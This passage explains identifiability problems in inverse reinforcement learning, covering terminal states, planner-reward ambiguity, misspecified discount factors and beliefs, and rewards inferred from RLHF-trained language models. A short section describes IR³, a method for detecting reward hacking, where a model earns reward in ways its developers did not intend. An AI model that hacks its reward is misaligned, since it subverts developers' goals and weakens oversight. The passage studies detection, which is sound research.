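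Their solution is to learn the value of the end. They add an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and they include it in both the expert's and the program's records. The classifier can then learn whether the expert tends to reach the end, and gives the end state a reward r_end of either sign. At the last real step, the value of what follows is

γ · r_end / (1 − γ)

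With γ = 0.99, this is 99 times r_end, so small errors in r_end have large effects. Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much less stable when they used this formula directly than when the program learned the value step by step. With the end state included, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks.

Kang's lecture notes formulate the newer methods, IQ-Learn and GLADIUS, for problems that never end, so an analyst whose episodes do end still has to add an end state. GLADIUS also needs a known reward for the reference action in that state, which makes the otherwise hidden terminal value an explicit assumption.

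An episode that really ends is different from one a time limit interrupts. When the hopping robot falls, nothing it could do afterwards counts. If it is still hopping when the simulator reaches its step limit, only the recording has stopped, as in a short panel. Suppose hopping earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99. The last state before the limit is worth 100 if the robot could have continued indefinitely, but only 1 if the algorithm treats the limit as the end. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore add the end state only after true endings. But if the expert planned for it, the limit is a real deadline, and the state has to include the time remaining.

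### Rewards inferred from language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. Researchers have recently begun to use inverse reinforcement learning to try to recover that reward from the trained models' responses.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the trained model's responses as expert demonstrations and looks for a reward that separates them from other responses by a wide margin. This resembles the method of Ng and Russell, who chose the reward that most clearly favoured the observed policy over its alternatives. The 2024 paper reports that the recovered rewards are not unique.

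*IR³* (2026) compares the model before and after this training, with the aim of detecting reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. For a prompt x and a response y, it assumes that

π_after(y|x) = π_before(y|x) · exp( R(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where β sets the scale of the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A reward network sees one response from the trained model among several from the earlier one, and learns to pick it out. The probability that a given response is the right one is proportional to π_after/π_before. Z(x) is the same for all the responses, so it cancels, and the probability is proportional to exp(R(x,y)/β).

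Because Z(x) cancels, adding any function of the prompt to R does not change anything the network could learn from. One number per prompt therefore remains undetermined, just as one number per state did for the machine. An observer can compare the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, but not those of responses to different prompts. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy.

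The inferred reward also depends on the earlier model. Suppose the trained model gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B otherwise. If the earlier model gave each answer half the time, the inferred reward for A exceeds that for B by 1.386β. If it already gave them in the same proportions as the trained model, the two rewards are equal. The inferred reward therefore reflects only how training changed the model's preferences.

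*Learning from Failures* (2025) criticises earlier work on language models for treating all pairs of responses equally and so inheriting the usual ambiguity. It includes failures in the learning objective and claims that this provably improves identifiability. Using failures this way can narrow the set of rewards an algorithm considers, but no weighting of the examples can distinguish two rewards that give every response the same probability.

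Comparing whole responses to one prompt is a static choice, so the ambiguity is small. If the observer instead wants a reward for each word, potential shaping can move reward from one word to another without changing the total for any response. The same problem arises when a language model works as an agent over many steps.

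## Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

So far the observer has known how the agent turns a reward into choices and has had to infer only the reward. But people forget things, plan badly and misjudge odds in ways that no simple rule captures. An observer who has to infer both the choice rule and the reward from the same behavior faces much more ambiguity than potential shaping creates.

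In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including the agent's skills and biases, a planner. A planner and a reward together explain a policy if the planner, given that reward, produces the policy. Every reward can be part of such an explanation, because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward without some assumption about the planner.

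### Opposite rewards, same behaviour

Suppose an agent always takes the same action in each state. It might get a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other, and maximise its immediate reward. Or it might get −1 for that action and 0 for any other, and *minimise* its immediate reward. More generally, reversing both the sign of the reward and the way the agent responds to it leaves behaviour unchanged.

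Opposite rewards can also explain the machine operator's choices. If we multiply every reward by −1, all the action values change sign. If we also set λ to −1 in the soft choice rule, so that the operator prefers actions with lower values, the two minus signs cancel and the operator still keeps 80 per cent of new machines and 40 per cent of worn ones. We excluded this explanation at the start by requiring λ to be positive.

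Watching the operator in more environments would not help, because the reversed pair fits there too. Offering the operator a premium of 1 for each replacement in one month would not help on its own either. If the share of new machines kept falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the operator may like money and pursue what they like, or dislike money and pursue what they dislike. The experiment distinguishes between these explanations only if the observer assumes that the operator wants the premium.

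Anyone who acts on the inferred reward risks a large loss. Everitt and colleagues (2017) showed that whatever policy a program follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to inferred rewards. If the agent's behaviour is compatible with every reward, observing it can't rule out the one that makes the program's loss this large.

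### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. A program for the simplest pair that explains a policy needs only a few extra instructions to apply the planner to the reward, which gives the policy, and a few more to define a new reward of 1 for each action the policy takes. The program for a planner that maximises immediate reward is also very short. Pairing that planner with the new reward therefore gives an explanation at most slightly longer than the simplest one, although it only restates the behaviour.

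Reversing both the reward function and the model of how the person chooses adds only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite. This remains true when the measure of complexity includes running time.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express the basic operations briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that the intended explanation is much more complex than the trivial ones. It must include the sizes of people's biases, such as how much the last digits of a person's social security number affect what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Even if this conjecture is wrong, the intended reward and its opposite are still about equally simple.

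### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree about what others want and what counts as a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about both. They call these normative assumptions. The soft choice rule with positive λ is one, because it implies that worse actions are mistakes and that larger mistakes are rarer.

A more realistic model of the agent would include specific errors. Evans and colleagues (2015) inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Modelling errors this way works only for biases that the observer has thought to include.

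An observer can also learn the planner from tasks where people's preferences are known. For example, if people play a game for money, the observer can compare their moves with the best moves, learn how the two differ, and use this to interpret behaviour in tasks where the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this idea and a method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties in learning the planner and the reward in separate steps.

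Learning from known tasks works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in those tasks as in the ones where their reward is unknown. If the operator uses the same planner at work and at cards, and we know that they want to win at cards, then we can rule out a planner that seeks bad outcomes, at work as well as at cards. But someone who plans several moves ahead in a familiar game may not plan years ahead when buying machinery.

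### Which errors are harmless

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate study how much error reward inference can tolerate. Let f be the choice rule the observer assumes and g the one the agent follows. The observer sees the policy that g produces from the true reward, and may infer any reward that would produce this policy under f. The rule f is robust to the error if every such reward is equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate also require that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the observer would infer a reward equivalent to the true one if the agent did follow f.

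"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or only that they have the same optimal policies. Under the stricter definition, Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the soft choice rule still leads to an equivalent reward if λ is wrong, but not if the rule is wrong in any other way. Only shaping, redistribution and positive scaling preserve the ranking of policies. Of these, only scaling affects the policy, and it does so exactly as changing λ would. A wrong λ is therefore the only error whose effect on the policy could also come from a change in the reward that preserves the ranking.

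If the operator's λ is 2 but the observer assumes 1, the inferred rewards are half their true size. They still rank every maintenance plan correctly, but forecasts that add a known amount to a reward can be wrong. For example, a one-month premium of 1 for each replacement would reduce the share of new machines kept to 71 per cent, but the observer would predict 60 per cent.

Suppose the model assumes that an agent chooses noisily now but expects to act perfectly later. If the inferred reward must rank policies correctly, this assumption tolerates the same narrow range of errors. If the reward only has to give the right optimal policies, the assumption works for any agent that has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. The assumption that the agent behaves perfectly tolerates no error in either case.

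### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate's most surprising result is that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a badly wrong reward. The machine shows how this happens. The operator's discount factor is 0.9, but suppose the observer assumes 0.89. The candidate rewards are then

log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.89 · E[ v(s′) | s,a ]

This is a correct candidate reward plus an error of 0.01 · E[ v(s′) | s,a ]. The behaviour does not restrict v, so the error can be arbitrarily large. With v(N) = −100 and v(W) = 0, the error lowers the reward by 1 when a new machine is certain to follow, and by 0.5 when the chance is even. A program that maximised the resulting reward with γ = 0.9 would never replace a machine, although the best plan under every correct candidate is to keep new machines and replace worn ones.

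A mistake about the transition probabilities has the same effect if the reward may depend on the next state. As with the cheaper make of machine, large gains and losses that cancel under one set of probabilities don't cancel under another, even if the observer only mistakes a wear probability of 0.5 for 0.51. If the reward depends only on the state and action, a large v can still magnify the error.

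Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance that ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. It ranges from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1, for opposite rewards. They prove that even an arbitrarily small error in γ can produce a distance of at least 0.5, provided that actions affect the next state in at least one state. The same holds for errors in the transitions. The result covers any choice rule whose behaviour is unaffected by shaping (for a wrong γ) or redistribution (for wrong transitions), so a more realistic model of human noise would not avoid it.

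These theorems describe the worst case, which the examples reached only by using huge numbers. An observer who knows that replacing has zero reward in both states would estimate the reward for keeping a worn machine as 0.57 instead of 0.58. The practical danger is greatest when an algorithm picks v arbitrarily or an observer's γ is far from the true value.

Small errors in the recorded policy have a similar worst case. Two opposite rewards that are both close to zero lead to almost random behaviour, so a slight change in the observed frequencies can lead to inferring one instead of the other. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding very small rewards to limit this problem.

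### Mistaken beliefs

An agent can also have wrong beliefs about transition probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet. Her opponent Bob can win only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confidence that he will. She makes the same call in both cases, although her preferences and beliefs are opposite. Watching her when she knows Bob's cards would help, because we would then know what she believes.

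For the machine, let b be the probability with which the operator *believes* that a new machine will wear out if they keep it. Suppose that replacing has zero reward and the operator is right about everything else. Then D is still 1.10, because it follows from the replacement rates, and

r(N,keep) = 1.386 + 0.99b

Every value of the operator's believed probability b between 0 and 1 fits the records when paired with some reward between 1.39 and 2.38. The actual probability is 0.5, so an observer who assumes the operator's belief is correct infers a reward of 1.88. If the operator believes the probability is 0.8, the true reward is 2.18, and the observer has mistaken the operator's pessimism about new machines for a weaker liking for them.

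The difference matters if someone corrects the belief. On learning the true probability, the pessimistic operator would see that new machines last longer and are worth more than expected. The operator would then keep 83 per cent of new machines instead of 80, and 35 per cent of worn machines instead of 40. The observer who assumed correct beliefs would predict no change.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

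If beliefs and γ are also unknown, the machine example has nine unknowns: four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and the discount factor. There are still only two observed choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who know the reward can drop the usual assumption of correct beliefs and infer the agent's beliefs instead.

In tennis, a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and chooses whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether top professionals choose well. A server who knows the odds and varies the direction should be equally likely to win the game with every serve strategy in the mix, since otherwise the server could win more often by using the better ones more. The paper rejects this equality. For most of the elite servers, a strategy computed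 by dynamic programming would significantly raise the probability of winning.

Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues attribute the lost games to distorted beliefs about which serves work. If the reward is taken as known and the form of the beliefs is somewhat restricted, the serve choices reveal what the players believe. This conclusion depends on the assumed reward being correct, because a player who avoids a certain serve to protect a sore shoulder would look like someone who underestimates how well it works. The computed gain from changing serves also assumes that receivers would not adapt.

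Laboratory experiments give the researcher more control over the reward. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) uses a version of the soft choice rule to infer beliefs in experiments where people classify evidence into two categories. If a correct answer pays 1 and a person believes with probability b that the answer is A, the log odds of answering A are (2b − 1)/λ, where λ is the noise in the person's choices. Someone who answers A 73 per cent of the time could be certain of A and have λ = 1, or believe A with probability 0.75 and have λ = 0.5. To separate belief from noise, the researcher needs to vary the evidence and assume something about how beliefs respond to it. The paper finds that the best human participants come close to using the evidence correctly, as do the most advanced versions of ChatGPT it tested.

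Even a cash prize does not fully determine the reward if money is worth more in some situations than in others. Someone who buys fire insurance may think a fire is likely, or may expect to need money badly after one. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) proposes adding a second uncertain event that is connected with the first but doesn't matter to the person once it is known whether the first has happened. Choices can then reveal how likely the person thinks the second event is with and without a fire, and Tsakas derives the person's beliefs about the fire from this.

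Economists can sometimes recover both beliefs and rewards without knowing either in advance. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) describes a 2021 study that does this for dynamic choices, using variation in choice probabilities and variables excluded from the reward. In the machine example, an announcement could serve as such a variable. Suppose the firm announces that it will pay a premium of 1 for each replacement next month. This month's rewards stay the same, but a worn machine becomes more valuable next month, so the log odds of keeping a worn machine rise by 0.37 this month. The log odds of keeping a new machine rise by only b times as much, where b is the probability the operator assigns to it being worn next month, so dividing the second change by the first gives the operator's belief.

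The method needs a lot of data. The operator would keep 82.8 per cent of new machines this month if b = 0.5 and 84.3 per cent if b = 0.8. That difference of 1.5 percentage points is about the same size as the standard error of the share when there are 600 new machines.

Rawat and Rust note that few researchers have worked on distinguishing mistaken beliefs from an inability to plan. The tennis and laboratory studies attribute poor choices to beliefs, but a player who knew the odds and could not work out the best strategy might serve the same way.

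### Other distributions of hidden tastes

Another assumption is that hidden tastes have a Gumbel distribution. Rawat and Rust call this restrictive but say economists use it because it gives simple formulas. A different distribution may change the results little. Suppose the difference between the operator's tastes for keeping and replacing has a normal distribution with the same variance. If replacing has zero reward, D rises from 1.10 to 1.21 and the reward for keeping a worn machine rises from 0.58 to 0.63. A short-sighted operator would still keep 87 per cent of new machines and 64 per cent of worn ones.

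A more unusual distribution can distort the inferred reward more. Suppose that 15 per cent of machines each month, new or worn, develop an unrecorded fault and have to be replaced. Many replacements that look like decisions were then forced, so the operator must like keeping machines more than the records suggest. The reward for keeping a worn machine is now 1.56, and a short-sighted operator would keep 83 per cent of new machines and 70 per cent of worn ones. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that mistakes about which options people had can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

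Bayesian methods by Imai and colleagues (2009) and Norets (2009) simulate the hidden tastes along with the unknown rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, this lets researchers use other distributions and allow tastes to persist from one period to the next. These methods solve a computational problem, but researchers still cannot determine from choices alone which distribution is right, as Magnac and Thesmar showed.

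Recent work also raises the possibility that the randomness in choices doesn't come from tastes. Under rational inattention, people decide how much information to gather before they act, and make errors because learning more isn't worth the effort. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* combines this idea with hidden tastes. The unknown distribution in its model includes the person's own prior beliefs about the payoffs, which need not match how payoffs vary across the population.

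Matějka and McKay (2015) showed that when information is costly, choice probabilities in a single decision can follow a formula like the soft choice rule. In their general version, each action's probability is also proportional to how often the person takes that action overall. The machine's operator keeps 64 per cent of all machines. If the operator were short-sighted and inattentive in this way, with λ = 1, an observer using the ordinary soft choice rule would overstate the reward for keeping a machine relative to replacing it by log(0.64/0.36) = 0.58 in both states.
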